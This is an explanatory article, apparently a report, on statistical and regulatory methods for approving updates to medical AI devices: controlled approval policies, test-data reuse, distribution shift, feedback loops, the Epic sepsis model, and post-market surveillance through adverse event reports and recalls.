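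The other controlled policy, aACP-BABR, allows more bad approvals when a developer makes real progress. It measures progress by benchmarks, which are approved versions that also tested better than the previous benchmark. The policy limits the number of bad approvals divided by one plus the number of new benchmarks. It similarly limits benchmarks that were not really better. Feng and colleagues chose not to divide by the number of approvals, because a developer could inflate that number by switching back and forth between two nearly equal versions.

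The window length is a compromise. With an infinite window, the developer would never get any of the budget back, and eventually almost no version could pass. With a window of 15 time points and monthly proposals, the policy allows an average of up to one bad approval every 75 months, or a little over six years. A regulator might accept that rate for a stroke alert whose output radiologists check, but the total number of bad approvals could still grow over time.

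### What the simulations found

Feng and colleagues ran five simulations, each 50 times. The table shows sensitivity in four of them. For the first two, it gives the final version's sensitivity, and for the others, the average over the whole period, which better reflects what patients would have experienced.

| Policy | Gradual decline (final) | Rises and falls (final) | Retraining on more data (average) | Large improvements (average) |
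|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lock the first version | 78.8% | 69.7% | 57.4% | 68.2% |
| Approve everything | no useful output | 71.1% | 92.2% | 79.0% |
| Compare with the first version | 77.9% | 74.9% | 84.5% | 77.9% |
| Compare with the latest version | 71.5% | 80.1% | 84.0% | 77.1% |
| aACP-BAC | 77.8% | 79.9% | 82.5% | 75.3% |
| aACP-BABR | 77.7% | 79.9% | 82.5% | 75.7% |

In the gradual-decline simulation, each proposed update lowered either sensitivity or specificity by 2.5 points and raised the other by 1.25, and the developer alternated which one fell. Each proposal could therefore pass as an improvement in one respect, but after two of them both measures were 1.25 points lower. When proposals were compared with the latest version, about nine updates passed over 200 time points, and sensitivity fell from 78.8% to 71.5%. Under aACP-BAC, about one update passed and sensitivity ended at 77.8%.

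Comparing each proposal with the first version prevented the decline just as well and is much simpler. It did worse in the simulation where proposals improved for 15 time points and then alternately got worse and better. The first version had a sensitivity of only 69.7%, so once the product had improved, proposals much worse than the current version could beat it. The developer released about 42 updates, and the final version was about 5 percentage points less sensitive than under the controlled policies. Comparison with the latest version gave the best result in this simulation. Each of the two simple comparisons failed in one simulation, while the controlled policies did well in both.

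FDA's recommendation to compare each new version with both the original and the last modified version would stop the decline in the first simulation, but it would work less well after performance has risen. Suppose sensitivity rises from 70% to 80% and then slips by a point or two with each update. New versions would pass the comparison with the original until the whole gain was lost, and they might always pass the comparison with the last version. Comparing with every approved version prevents this but requires more tests.

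The controlled policies were slower to approve good updates. In the retraining simulation, every policy except locking ended at about the same sensitivity, but the average over the period was 82.5% under aACP-BAC, compared with 92.2% when the developer released everything. Most of that gap is a cost of testing at all, because comparison with the latest version averaged only 84.0%. The error budget itself cost another 1.5 points. In the simulation where each proposal was 4 points better on both measures than the version in use, the error budget cost about 1.5 to 2 points on average. (The paper's text puts the final versions 4 points apart in that simulation, but its table shows almost no difference at the end.)

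The remaining simulation is the most worrying for a regulator. Performance rose and fell over time, and every proposal was worse on average than the version in use. Error rates stayed low as long as the ranking of the versions stayed the same, but when the ranking changed, bad proposals looked better at certain moments and the policy approved some of them. Final sensitivity was 63.3%, compared with 77.3% for a locked model. The final figure depends on where in the cycle the simulation stopped, but average sensitivity was also lower, at 68.7% against 71.2%. Feng and colleagues therefore recommend checking that rankings are reasonably stable before using either controlled policy.

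For the long run, they rely on the expert review mentioned earlier, which takes place every couple of years. American change plans have no such schedule, but an expiry date on each plan could introduce one. Renewal doesn't have to be slow, since FDA already says that a Special 510(k) may be enough to modify a plan.

### Using the same test cases again

The policies above rely on a continuing supply of new labelled cases, and the simulations used hundreds at each time point. Few makers of medical software have that many. FDA's *Performance Evaluation Methods for Evolving Artificial Intelligence (AI)-Enabled Medical Devices* says that good test sets are expensive and that companies want to reuse them. It warns that repeated use can produce misleadingly good results, and says that safe methods of reuse are still needed.

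The effect can be large even if nobody trains a model on the test cases. In *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015) created 20,000 artificial cases, each with 10,000 random measurements and a random label, so no model could be expected to be right more than half the time. They used half of the cases for training and half for testing. An imaginary analyst kept only measurements that seemed related to the label in both halves, then combined the 500 that looked strongest in the training half into a model. The model was over 63% accurate on the test set but no better than a coin flip on fresh cases. The test score was too high because the analyst had used the test set to help choose the measurements.

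Engineers who repeatedly adjust a model against the same test accidentally tailor it to that test, because they keep the changes that happened to suit the test cases.

The remedies limit what developers learn from each test. Thresholdout, an algorithm by Dwork and colleagues, hides the test cases from the developer and compares a model's performance on the training data with its performance on the test set. If the two are close, it returns only the training figure. Otherwise, it returns the test figure with random noise added, which uses up part of a limited budget. In the coin-flip experiment, Thresholdout prevented the false result, although Dwork and colleagues used settings too loose for their formal proof to apply. In FDA's own example, which tests several types of model repeatedly on a small dataset, Thresholdout reduced the bias but made the performance estimates less certain.

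A stricter approach is to tell the developer only whether the new version passed. In *Sequential algorithmic modification with test data reuse*, Feng, Pennello and colleagues (2022) found that hiding the figures isn't enough to keep worse models from passing. Four of the six authors worked at FDA. In one simulation, the original model was already as good as possible, so every change made it worse. A developer tried 50 changes on the same 100 test cases, adjusting later attempts according to which earlier ones passed. With a 10% error rate per test and no correction for repeated testing, at least one worse model passed in 75% of runs. The tests indicated a gain of at least 0.02 in AUC, the probability that a model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one, when the true AUC had fallen by 0.025 on average.

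The correction has to cover every version the developer might have proposed after every possible sequence of passes and fails. For T tests there are 2ᵀ − 1 such versions, which is 3 for two tests and 1,023 for ten. If Fibresolve's maker tested a tenth version on the same 300 patients and divided a 5% error rate equally among all 1,023, that version would have to pass at an error rate of about 0.005%, so an ordinary pass on such a heavily used test set would be weak evidence.

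Even so, reusing one test set can require fewer scans in total than collecting a new set for each test. Fifteen tests give 32,767 possibilities. If the total error rate is 10% and the other figures match the paired example, the maker needs a single test set of about 3,600 scans. Fifteen separate test sets, with the 10% divided equally among them, would need about 1,400 scans each, or more than 20,000 in total.

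Feng and colleagues' 2022 paper also shows how to make the correction less severe. When a version passes, the developer can reuse its share of the error rate in later tests, which the paper calls alpha-recycling. The correction can also account for successive versions resembling each other and so tending to pass or fail together. Another method has the developer specify beforehand exactly how it would update the model if it ignored the test results. The closer the real updates stay to that plan, the smaller the correction. A company with a predetermined change control plan has already written down much of what this method requires.

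These refinements made a large difference in a simulation with 800 test cases and 15 tests, where most of the changes were real improvements. The simplest correction approved two updates on average, recycling raised this to 4.5, and the method with a plan specified beforehand raised it to 5.5. The final model's AUC was 0.80 with that last method and 0.75 with the simplest correction. The methods ranked in the same order on real intensive care data, using a test set of 500 admissions and a model that predicted episodes of low blood pressure 30 minutes ahead. The differences were smaller there because the model improved quickly at first and then levelled off.

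Pass-or-fail testing conflicts with another FDA recommendation, that the labelling describe how well the current version performs. If a company publishes a new sensitivity figure from the same test set after every update, its engineers can read the figure too, and a correction that accounts only for pass-or-fail results is no longer enough. Dwork and colleagues mention that a similar problem can be solved simply by keeping a separate dataset just for estimating performance. An independent body could hold both datasets, but the second would also become unreliable if the company used the published figures to decide what to change next.

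## Guarantees when patients, practice or labels change

A test on stored scans measures how well a program would have done on past patients. A regulator who uses the result as evidence about future patients has to assume that the two groups are exchangeable. Distribution shift is any change that breaks this assumption. It can happen when a company sells to new hospitals, doctors change how they treat people, or hospitals start to record a diagnosis differently.

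### What can change

In covariate shift, the mix of cases changes, but cases that look the same still have the same chance of disease. In the earlier example of 1,000 head scans, the program misread 20% of scans from an older scanner and 2.1% of the rest. If the older scanner's share rises from 5% to 20%, the overall error rate rises from 3% to 5.7%, above the upper bound of 4.1%, even though the program is no worse on either type of scan.

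In label shift, a condition becomes more or less common, but the patients who have it look the same as before. Sensitivity and specificity then stay fixed, but the share of false alarms grows as the condition becomes rarer, as the earlier stroke figures illustrated. For a program with 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity, 1,000 patients give these results:

| Patients with the condition | Correct alerts | False alarms | Share of alerts that are false |
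|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 450 | 50 | 10% |
| 200 | 180 | 80 | 31% |
| 50 | 45 | 95 | 68% |
| 20 | 18 | 98 | 84% |

The overall error rate is 10% in every row, so a bound on it would also hold. A regulator who worries that doctors will start to ignore alerts needs a separate limit on false alarms, calculated for each hospital's prevalence.

The relationship between cases and right answers can also change. *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts* (Podkopaev and Ramdas, 2021) gives the example of an infectious disease. A flu season makes the disease more common, which is label shift. But a mutation or a partly effective vaccine can change the symptoms, and then neither of the two simpler descriptions fits.

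Some shifts do no harm, and it's hard to tell which by looking. Podkopaev and Ramdas took a network trained on clean images of handwritten digits and tested it on distorted ones. Of the distortions they tried, which included blur and zigzag lines, only moving the digit within the image consistently hurt performance, though to a human eye that is arguably the mildest change.

### Reweighting old cases

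If only the mix of cases has changed, the maker can make an old test resemble the new patients by counting some cases more than others. *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift* (2019) does this for conformal prediction. Each calibration score gets a weight proportional to

w(x) = (how common such cases are now) / (how common they were in the calibration set)

When the older scanner's share rises from 5% to 20%, each of its scans gets a weight of 4 and every other scan gets a weight of 0.84. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* uses the same weighting strategy for label shift, with weights that depend on the diagnosis.

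Reweighting makes the results less reliable, because a few heavily weighted cases have a large influence on them. *Conformal Predictive Systems Under Covariate Shift* (2024) describes this as a loss of sample size. A common rule of thumb for the effective number of cases is (Σw)² / Σw². In the example, the 1,000 scans are equivalent to about 680 equally weighted ones. If the older scanner supplied half of all scans, they would be equivalent to only 190.

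The method also needs accurate weights. The company can count how many scans come from each type of scanner, but estimating how common each kind of brain image has become is much harder, so in practice someone would probably pick a few features and assume that nothing else important has changed. Weighting can't help if the calibration set contains no scans from a new scanner. Because the company estimates the weights from unlabelled scans, it also can't use those weights to check whether scans that look the same now have different correct labels.

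### Adjusting the threshold as cases arrive

Another method makes no assumptions about the shift. In adaptive conformal inference, which Gibbs and Candès (2021) introduced in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, the program changes its own threshold after every case:

αₜ₊₁ = αₜ + γ(α − errₜ)

Here α is the target error rate, αₜ is the rate the program aims for on case t, and errₜ is 1 if its list of diagnoses missed the right one and 0 otherwise. Gibbs and Candès used a step size γ of 0.005. With a target of 10%, a miss lowers αₜ by 0.0045, which makes the next lists longer, and a success raises it by 0.0005, so one miss in every ten cases leaves αₜ unchanged overall.

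They prove that, for any sequence of cases, the average error rate after T cases is close to the target. With these settings and a starting value of 10%, the two differ by at most 181/T. The hospital network described earlier saw 3,851 patients in twelve months, so after a year the average could still be off by as much as 4.7 percentage points. Guaranteeing a difference of at most 1 point would take 18,100 patients.

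The guarantee also covers only the average over time, so good months can offset a bad one. Eleven months with an error rate of about 7% and one month with 40% average to 10%. A program could meet the target by listing every possible diagnosis for nine patients and none for the tenth.

The method worked much better than that in practice. Gibbs and Candès used it to predict how much stock prices would fluctuate, and coverage stayed near 90% when averaged over 500 trading days at a time. With a fixed threshold, coverage for the mortgage company Fannie Mae's stock fell well below the target during the 2008 financial crisis. *Conformal Inference for Online Prediction with Arbitrary Distribution Shifts* (2022) develops a successor that also keeps coverage near the target over shorter periods, which is closer to what a regulator wants.

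Both versions require feedback on whether earlier predictions were right, which in medicine may take months to arrive. They also change the program's behaviour with every case, which amounts to updating it continuously. A company would presumably need a change plan that covers the adjustment rule itself.

### Tracking a released model's error rate

Podkopaev and Ramdas leave the model alone and raise an alarm when it gets worse. Their procedure has three steps:

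1. Before release, calculate an upper bound on the error rate from held-out cases.
2. After release, label incoming cases and keep updating an anytime-valid lower bound on the average error rate so far.
3. Raise the alarm when the lower bound exceeds the upper bound by more than a tolerance, such as 5 percentage points.

If the average never rises by more than the tolerance, the chance of ever raising an alarm is at most the limit the company chose, such as 5%. This is true for any kind of shift, as long as the cases are independent. But the guarantee limits only false alarms, so a real alarm may still come too late or not at all.

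An error rate averaged since release can hide a recent decline in performance for a long time. Suppose the error rate is 3% for two years and then jumps to 13%. If the tolerated increase is 5 points, the average takes another two years to pass 8%, even if the company measures it perfectly. Podkopaev and Ramdas describe a remedy, which is to start a new test at every time point so that later tests exclude data from the good years. The company must then expect a false alarm eventually. If each test has a 5% false alarm rate, the average time to the first false alarm is guaranteed to be at least 20 time points, or 20 months if the company starts a test every month.

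The procedure can handle late labels, but its alarm will also be late. *Clinical artificial intelligence quality improvement* suggests that a company monitor a substitute outcome that can be observed sooner. For a model that predicts whether patients will survive 30 days, the company could check how well it predicts survival at 5 days. This is useful as an early warning, but bounding the 5-day error rate does not bound the 30-day rate.

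*Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (Zhang, Cai and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that requires fewer expert labels. A second model provisionally labels many cases, and experts label a small sample to correct for its mistakes. Suppose the program's error rate is 4% according to the provisional labels on 10,000 cases. On the sample, it is 6% according to the experts and 5% according to the provisional labels. The estimate is 4 + (6 − 5) = 5%.

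The limit on false alarms holds however bad the second model is, although a bad one saves few expert labels. Zhang and colleagues contrast this with methods that use no true labels, which have to assume that the monitored model's predicted probabilities are well calibrated. That assumption is difficult to check without labels.

### Approving updates while conditions change

The approval policies in the previous section sometimes approved worse versions when the ranking of versions changed over time. To address this, *Learning how to approve updates to machine learning algorithms in non-stationary settings* (Feng, 2020) proposes a policy that adjusts its level of caution based on monitoring data.

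The policy runs several approval strategies side by side, ranging from one that rejects everything to one that releases every new version immediately. After each batch of labelled cases, it changes the weight of each strategy:

new weight ∝ old weight × exp(−λ × average loss)

λ sets how quickly strategies lose influence after performing badly. The software can also abstain, which might mean referring the patient to an expert. Abstaining counts as a fixed loss δ, and Feng proves that the average loss over the whole period stays below δ plus a chosen margin.

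The result is an unusual product that blends the outputs of several versions and abstains at random instead of on the most difficult cases. A company would have trouble defending a stroke alert that skipped some scans at random.

The proof needs three assumptions. No version's expected loss may rise by more than a known amount compared with the recent past. Each period must provide a representative sample of patients with gold-standard labels. And a single number must measure performance, so the policy can't control sensitivity and specificity separately. In Feng's simulations, the loss assigned to abstaining equalled the first model's loss and the margin was 60% of that loss, so the guarantee allowed an average loss up to 1.6 times that of the first model. This protection is weak, but it holds even when the policy's own decisions cause the shifts.

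In simulations, Feng's policy performed better than its guarantee. Each simulation had 50 time points with 75 labelled cases each. Repeated hypothesis tests worked well when the population was stable but poorly when it shifted after every approval. A more cautious strategy, designed for hostile conditions, showed the opposite pattern. Feng's policy, which chose among 12 strategies, matched or beat the best fixed strategy in all four scenarios.

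On real data, Feng's policy lost its advantage over simple tests. One experiment used intensive care records from 2009 to 2019 to predict deaths in hospital. A locked model's loss rose from 0.08 to 0.10 over that period. Releasing every retrained version gave the lowest average loss, 0.075, while Feng's policy and repeated tests both averaged about 0.08. In the other experiment, which predicted star ratings from Yelp reviews, the locked model's average error grew from 0.85 to 1.15 stars, and repeated tests did slightly better than Feng's policy. The main reason to use the more complicated policy is therefore protection against severe shifts. The experiments also show that a locked model's performance can change over time.

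### When a correct alarm looks false

Feng excludes software that predicts a treatment's effect, because nobody can observe what would have happened to the same patient without the treatment. A similar problem arises with ordinary predictions once doctors act on them.

Suppose 100 of 1,000 patients would deteriorate without treatment, and a program flags 80 of them along with 120 others. Its sensitivity is 80%, and 40% of its alerts are correct. Doctors treat everyone it flags and prevent half of the 80 deteriorations. The records show 60 deteriorations, of which the program flagged 40. Sensitivity appears to be 67%, and only 20% of the alerts appear correct. If the treatment always worked, the recorded sensitivity would be zero.

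*Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools* (Ansari, Baur and Admon, 2026) simulated this effect. The model did not change, but when alerts raised the share of patients who got treatment by 16 percentage points, the recorded sensitivity was off by about 40% of its true value, and the recorded share of correct alerts by about 65%.

An error tracker would raise an alarm about such a program, and a company might withdraw it even though it was helping patients. Mistakes in comparing versions can be more dangerous. Suppose an update no longer flags the 40 patients whom treatment saved. In the records, those patients count as false alarms, so the new version appears to have the same sensitivity and 40 fewer false alarms. It would easily pass a non-inferiority test, but after its release similar patients would go untreated and deteriorate.

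Of the 800 patients whom the program did not flag, 780 stayed well, and this one figure would be the same with or without the alerts. If the software influences doctors only through its alerts, a company can therefore still use ordinary records to bound how often unflagged patients deteriorate.

A hospital could recover the other figures by withholding alerts for randomly chosen patients, but that becomes hard to justify once doctors rely on the alerts. Ansari and colleagues instead estimate how many bad outcomes the extra treatment prevented and add them back. In the example, 40 recorded deteriorations plus 40 prevented ones make 80 correct alerts out of 200, which is the true 40%. The estimate is right only if the analysis accounts for every relevant difference between treated and untreated patients, and no test can confirm that. The method also handles only yes-or-no outcomes and one prediction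 per patient.

*Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* recommends models that predict what would happen under a specified treatment. Such models are best trained on randomized trial data, which many hospitals don't have.

Stroke alerts mostly avoid this problem. A blockage is visible on the scan whatever the doctors do next, so treatment doesn't change the right answer. Bounds on accuracy are therefore easier to trust for software that detects a condition than for software that predicts one.

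### Accurate models that harm patients

A model can also look better after release because it harms patients. In *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies*, van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues (2023) imagine a hospital that wants to give palliative radiotherapy to fewer patients with end-stage cancer and uses a model to reserve it for those likely to live longest. The model correctly predicts that patients with fast-growing tumours will die sooner, so the hospital stops treating them. But these tumours respond better to radiotherapy, so these were the patients who benefited most.

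Some invented figures show how this affects a test. Suppose half of the patients have slow-growing tumours and half have fast-growing ones. When everyone gets radiotherapy, 70% of the first group and 40% of the second survive for six months. If the second group doesn't get it, their survival falls to 20%. Overall survival then drops from 55% to 45%, but the model's AUC rises from 0.65 to 0.75.

A rising AUC is not always a bad sign, and the AUC can fall because a treatment works. This happens when a hospital that treated nobody before starts treating high-risk patients successfully. To interpret a change in AUC, a regulator has to know who was treated before and whether the model predicts a good outcome or a bad one.

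Calibration doesn't solve the problem either. Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that if a model is calibrated before and after its release, either it didn't change treatment decisions or it changed them only for patients whom the treatment doesn't affect. A rule that required models to stay calibrated would thus favour models that don't change patients' outcomes. The proofs cover a simple setting, with one yes-or-no characteristic and a hospital that previously treated everyone or no one. They show that harmful models can pass accuracy tests, but not how often this happens.

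Accuracy is therefore a reasonable endpoint for a regulator only when other evidence shows that acting on a correct output helps. Finding a blockage sooner probably meets that condition, but predicting who will die soon may not. Van Amsterdam and colleagues criticize the FDA's principles for change plans because the monitoring they describe seems to focus on predictive performance. They would prefer a trial that randomly chooses which caregivers get the model. A company could not run such a trial every month, but it could run one for the first version and another when an update would substantially change who gets treated.

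### The Epic sepsis model

Sepsis is an extreme reaction to infection and a leading cause of death in hospitals. In 2018, Epic Systems, a large American supplier of medical records software, released a model to predict sepsis, and hundreds of hospitals adopted it. Epic reported an AUC between 0.76 and 0.83. In 2021, *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* reported an AUC of 0.63, based on 38,455 hospitalizations at the University of Michigan. The model missed 1,709 of 2,552 sepsis cases, or 67%, even though it generated alerts for 18% of hospitalizations. About 12% of those alerts were correct.

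Much of the gap came from the labels. According to University of Michigan IHPI's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, Epic had identified sepsis from billing codes and dated its onset to when a clinician intervened. The Michigan team used a definition closer to official ones and excluded scores from patients already being treated. Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, said that Epic's analysis wasn't wrong but used a different definition. A valid bound calculated using Epic's labels would still have misled hospitals that wanted to catch sepsis before their doctors did.

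Other hospitals got very different results. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* combined three studies with 922,754 cases and found an average AUC of 0.65. Its heterogeneity index was 99.7%, which means chance explains almost none of the variation between sites. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* cites AUCs ranging from 0.47, which is worse than guessing, to 0.83.

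Epic released a second version in 2022, which each hospital can fine-tune on its own records. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it on 227,091 hospital visits in four health systems:

| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visits with sepsis | 4.1% | 6.4% | 3.5% | 1.8% |
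| AUC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Score at which sensitivity is 60% | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Specificity | 83% | 88% | 94% | 96% |
| Share of alerts that are correct | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |

The updated version performed better than the first at every site, but no single threshold would suit all four. If Michigan had used Emory's threshold of 37, its sensitivity would have been below 60%. MetroHealth had higher specificity than Oregon, but a smaller share of its alerts were correct because sepsis was less common among its patients.

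The 60% sensitivity figure also excludes some patients. At Michigan, 30% of sepsis cases began within the first hour, before a blood count was available, and the model can't make reliable predictions without one. If those cases count as missed, sensitivity falls to about 42%.

Feedback from the alerts may have made the model look more accurate than it was. The definition of sepsis required doctors to order cultures and antibiotics, so an alert that prompted those orders could help create the label that confirmed it. Wong and colleagues found that sepsis rates stayed close to earlier levels, which makes a large effect less likely.

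Local testing was practical for sepsis because Michigan collected 1,345 cases in four months, enough to estimate sensitivity to within about 3 percentage points. A hospital would need far longer to collect that many cases of a rare condition.

### How far a bound can stretch

A bound from an old test keeps some value if someone can put an upper limit on how much the population has changed. Suppose at most 5% of future scans come from outside the population the maker tested. If the program could get all of those scans wrong, the bound rises from 4.1% to 8.9%. If the limit is 20%, the bound rises to 23%, which is too loose to be of much use.

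Comparisons between versions are more robust if the company runs both on current cases. The versions' error rates can differ by no more than the share of cases on which they disagree, however hospitals define the right answer. The same reasoning applies to harm from an update. If two versions agree on 99.5% of patients, and the software affects each patient only through its recommendation for that patient, switching versions can change the survival rate by at most 0.5 percentage points. But the comparison shows only that the update changed little, and the old version may already be failing at that hospital.

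Regulators can therefore assume that test data represent actual use only for the hospitals and months that supplied the data. A regulator could list in each approval the sites the guarantee covers and the date the guarantee expires, and base renewal on newly labelled local cases. Software that guides treatment would also need evidence that patients are doing better, because its accuracy can rise while their survival falls.

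## What surveillance after release can detect

A regulator who accepts a statistical bound depends on surveillance to find failures in places and times that the test didn't cover. In the United States, surveillance mostly means waiting for someone to report that a device harmed a patient or nearly did.

### Reports, recalls and ordered studies

*A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices* (Babic, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) describes FDA's reporting rules for medical devices. A manufacturer must report any death or serious injury that its device may have contributed to. It must also report any malfunction that would be likely to cause death or serious injury if it happened again. It usually has 30 days to report, or five working days if it has to act to prevent substantial harm to the public. Hospitals must report deaths and serious injuries but not malfunctions. Doctors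 and patients may report any problem but don't have to.

For decades, FDA published these reports in the MAUDE (Manufacturer and User Facility Device Experience) database. In March 2026, it launched a replacement that publishes reports in real time, and it planned to move device reports there by the end of May. Morgan Lewis' *Adverse Events Centralized* (2026) notes that the duty to report hasn't changed. Faster publication helps only after someone notices and reports a problem.

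When a company finds a defect, it may recall the product. For software, a recall often means sending out a correction, and hospitals can keep using the device.

FDA can also order a company to study a device already on sale if the device is moderate- or high-risk and its failure would probably have serious health consequences. A stroke alert could qualify. For the riskiest products, FDA can make a study a condition of approval. Ordered studies generally last up to three years. A company that updates its model every month would release 36 versions in that time, so the results could describe versions no longer in use.

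Even for ordinary devices, reports are often late or vague. Manufacturers submit more than 95% of them, and over three and a half years nearly 30% were late or lacked dates, according to RAPS, a society for regulatory professionals. *Medical device makers have gotten worse at disclosing when their products harm* (Kenner, 2026) describes a newer study of summary reports, in which a manufacturer can combine many events in one filing. In 57% of these reports, the manufacturer identified no problem with the device or its use. Another 11% wrongly stated that they covered a single event, which hid nearly 12,000 events.

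### Why small declines go unreported

This reporting system works well for detecting broken hardware. If a hip implant cracks, the patient and the surgeon both find out and know it shouldn't have happened. In FDA's counts for April to August 2026, the most common problem was an implant failing to fuse with the bone, with 172,790 entries, compared with 11,850 for "computer software problem".

Nobody can tell from a single missed diagnosis whether an update caused it. A stroke alert with 95% sensitivity misses one blockage in twenty even when it works as its maker promised. If an update raises the miss rate from 5% to 8%, five of every eight misses would have happened anyway.

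Babic and colleagues give a similar example. Suppose a program tells each of 100 patients that they have an 80% chance of a disease, and only 30 of them have it. The program is wrong about the group, but any one healthy patient could have been among the 20% expected not to have the disease. Someone would have to look at all 100 patients together to see the error, and an adverse event report usually describes only one.

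Users may not report more obvious failures either. Babic and colleagues imagine doctors who find a triage tool useless and ignore it, which is not a reportable event. Harrison.ai argued in a petition to FDA that radiologists readily detect changes in this kind of software by looking at the images. Carey reports that FDA rejected this claim, partly because a radiologist reading a screening mammogram often needs a biopsy to tell a correct alarm from a false one.

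The American Hospital Association complained to the FDA that the reporting tool offers only the categories malfunction, injury and death. It suggested adding fields for unstable algorithms and for patients who differ from those in the training data. The extra fields might prompt hospitals to look for such problems, but a hospital would still have to measure a change before reporting it.

### What the reports about AI devices contain

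Babic and colleagues matched 823 AI devices that the FDA authorized from 2010 to 2023 with 943 adverse event reports. Two products account for 63% of the reports. One identifies microbes in laboratory samples, and the other is a blood glucose meter that works with a phone app. The reporters classified 91% of the events as malfunctions and two as deaths. According to both death reports, the device had not caused the death.

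The product code that covers stroke alerts such as ContaCT had just two reports. The hospital network described earlier treated 220 patients with major blockages in twelve months, so even a 5% miss rate would have meant about 11 misses there in that time. Most of those misses may have done no harm, because radiologists still read the scans. But the number of reports is a poor measure of how often the software fails.

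A large number of reports doesn't prove that a product is bad either. The glucose meter's maker may simply have been diligent about reporting, and some of the failures came from users, including one who had used expired test strips. A hospital patient got a negative result from software that analyses blood flow in the heart, and a later scan showed it was wrong. The company reported an injury, then found that one of its analysts had made the mistake. The database also doesn't record how often hospitals use each device, so nobody can calculate a failure rate from the reports.

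None of the 943 reports gave the location of the event, and 32% gave no date, compared with 22% of reports on medical devices overall. Without a date, an investigator can't work out which version was probably in use.

Nobody seems to have published the share of reports that name the software version. Babic and colleagues measured how often four fields were empty, but the version wasn't one of them. In *From model failure to system harm*, Sebin and Karaman Sebin (2026) cite a study in which 44.9% of radiology AI devices had received version updates. They add that existing records only partly connect such updates with later adverse events.

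The TruDi surgical navigation system was already on sale when a software change added AI to it. Two patients who suffered strokes have sued, and one of the lawsuits claims that the product was arguably safer before the change. Reuters' *As AI enters the operating room, reports arise of botched surgeries* notes that the FDA's reports may be incomplete and aren't meant to establish causes. The system's current owner says the reports show only that surgeons were using it when something went wrong. To compare the product before and after the change, an investigator would need the number of operations and injuries with each version.

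### Recalls and missing clinical studies

Recalls at least show that a company acknowledged a problem. Lee, Kramer and colleagues (2025) looked up 950 AI devices in FDA's recall database for *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*. They found 182 recalls of 60 devices. Companies attributed 109 of the recalls to diagnostic or measurement errors. Of the 182 recalls, 43% came within a year of clearance, about twice the rate for 510(k) devices in general.

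Devices without reported clinical validation had 2.8 times the odds of a recall, with a 95% interval from 1.6 to 4.7. This estimate adjusts for company type, year of clearance and medical specialty, but not for whether the product included hardware.

The omission could matter a great deal. Ren, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, studied a similar list of 903 devices, of which 43 had been subject to a recall. The rate was 12.1% for products that combined software with hardware and 2.1% for software alone. They also compared devices by the clinical evidence in FDA's public documents:

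| Clinical performance study | Devices | Recalled |
|---|---|---|
| Reported | 505 | 2.6% |
| None | 218 | 7.8% |
| Information missing | 180 | 7.2% |

The difference shrinks once the analysis adjusts for hardware and other characteristics. For a typical radiology product with no reported safety problems, the estimated risk of a recall within a year was 4.9% without a clinical study and 3.7% with one. Both intervals run from under 2% to over 12%. A link between missing studies and recalls is plausible, since a clinical study can reveal defects before release, but the evidence for it is weaker than it appears from the raw rates.

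Many recalls are also unrelated to diagnostic accuracy. *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* found that software issues caused 75% of 113 recalls, with examples including lost scans, delays in starting the hardware and wrong doses of medication. A test on stored images would miss most of these problems, so surveillance can detect failures that a bound on accuracy doesn't cover. *Regulatory Insights From 27 Years of Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning–Enabled Medical Device Recalls* identifies software changes as a notable cause of recalls and recommends thorough checks after each change.

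In Ren and colleagues' data, the median time from authorization to recall was 458 days, long enough for 15 monthly versions. A faulty version may typically stay in use for less time than that, since the defect could have arrived with a later update. The recall record also probably leaves out many short-lived faults. Lee and colleagues could not count software updates that companies didn't label as recalls, so a fault that a company quietly fixes in its next release doesn't appear in these studies.

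### The European duty to look for problems

The European device regulation requires every manufacturer to have a surveillance plan and to actively collect data on its product's performance for as long as the product is in use. For all but the lowest-risk devices, the manufacturer must summarize the findings at least every one or two years, depending on the risk. Every manufacturer must also report a statistically significant rise in certain incidents, even if the individual incidents aren't serious, and specify in its plan beforehand how it will test for such a rise.

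The duty to test for a rise in incidents is much better suited to detecting a small increase in missed diagnoses. But the manufacturer chooses the test and can count only the incidents it learns about. *AI medical device post-market surveillance regulations*, a set of recommendations from the European Society of Radiology, notes that the regulation has no requirements specific to AI. Manufacturers depend on users to report missed findings, but in a survey by the society, only 29% of respondents who used AI devices said they were familiar with the rules on devices and surveillance.

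European data contain warnings that the American reports lack. Ren and colleagues collected safety notices, in which manufacturers announce corrective actions, from regulators' websites in 18 countries. They found 25 AI devices with a European notice but no matching report in MAUDE, and 7 of those devices had an American recall. But combining such sources is laborious. *Current challenges and the way forwards for regulatory databases of artificial intelligence* reports that the search had to be adapted for each regulator's database, partly because official device names have no codes for AI.

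### How long a decline can stay hidden

Suppose a hospital avoids all these reporting problems. It compares every output of its stroke alert with the right answer and sees ten patients with a blockage each week. An update then raises the miss rate from 5% to 8%. The number of patients it needs in order to detect the change is roughly

n = (1.645 × √(p₀(1 − p₀)) + 0.842 × √(p₁(1 − p₁)))² / (p₁ − p₀)²

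where p₀ is the old miss rate and p₁ the new one. The two constants again stand for a 5% chance of a false alarm and an 80% chance of detecting the decline. With p₀ = 0.05 and p₁ = 0.08, n is about 380 patients, or 38 weeks. By then the hospital would expect 19 misses at the old rate and about 30 at the new one, and the test would raise an alarm at 27.

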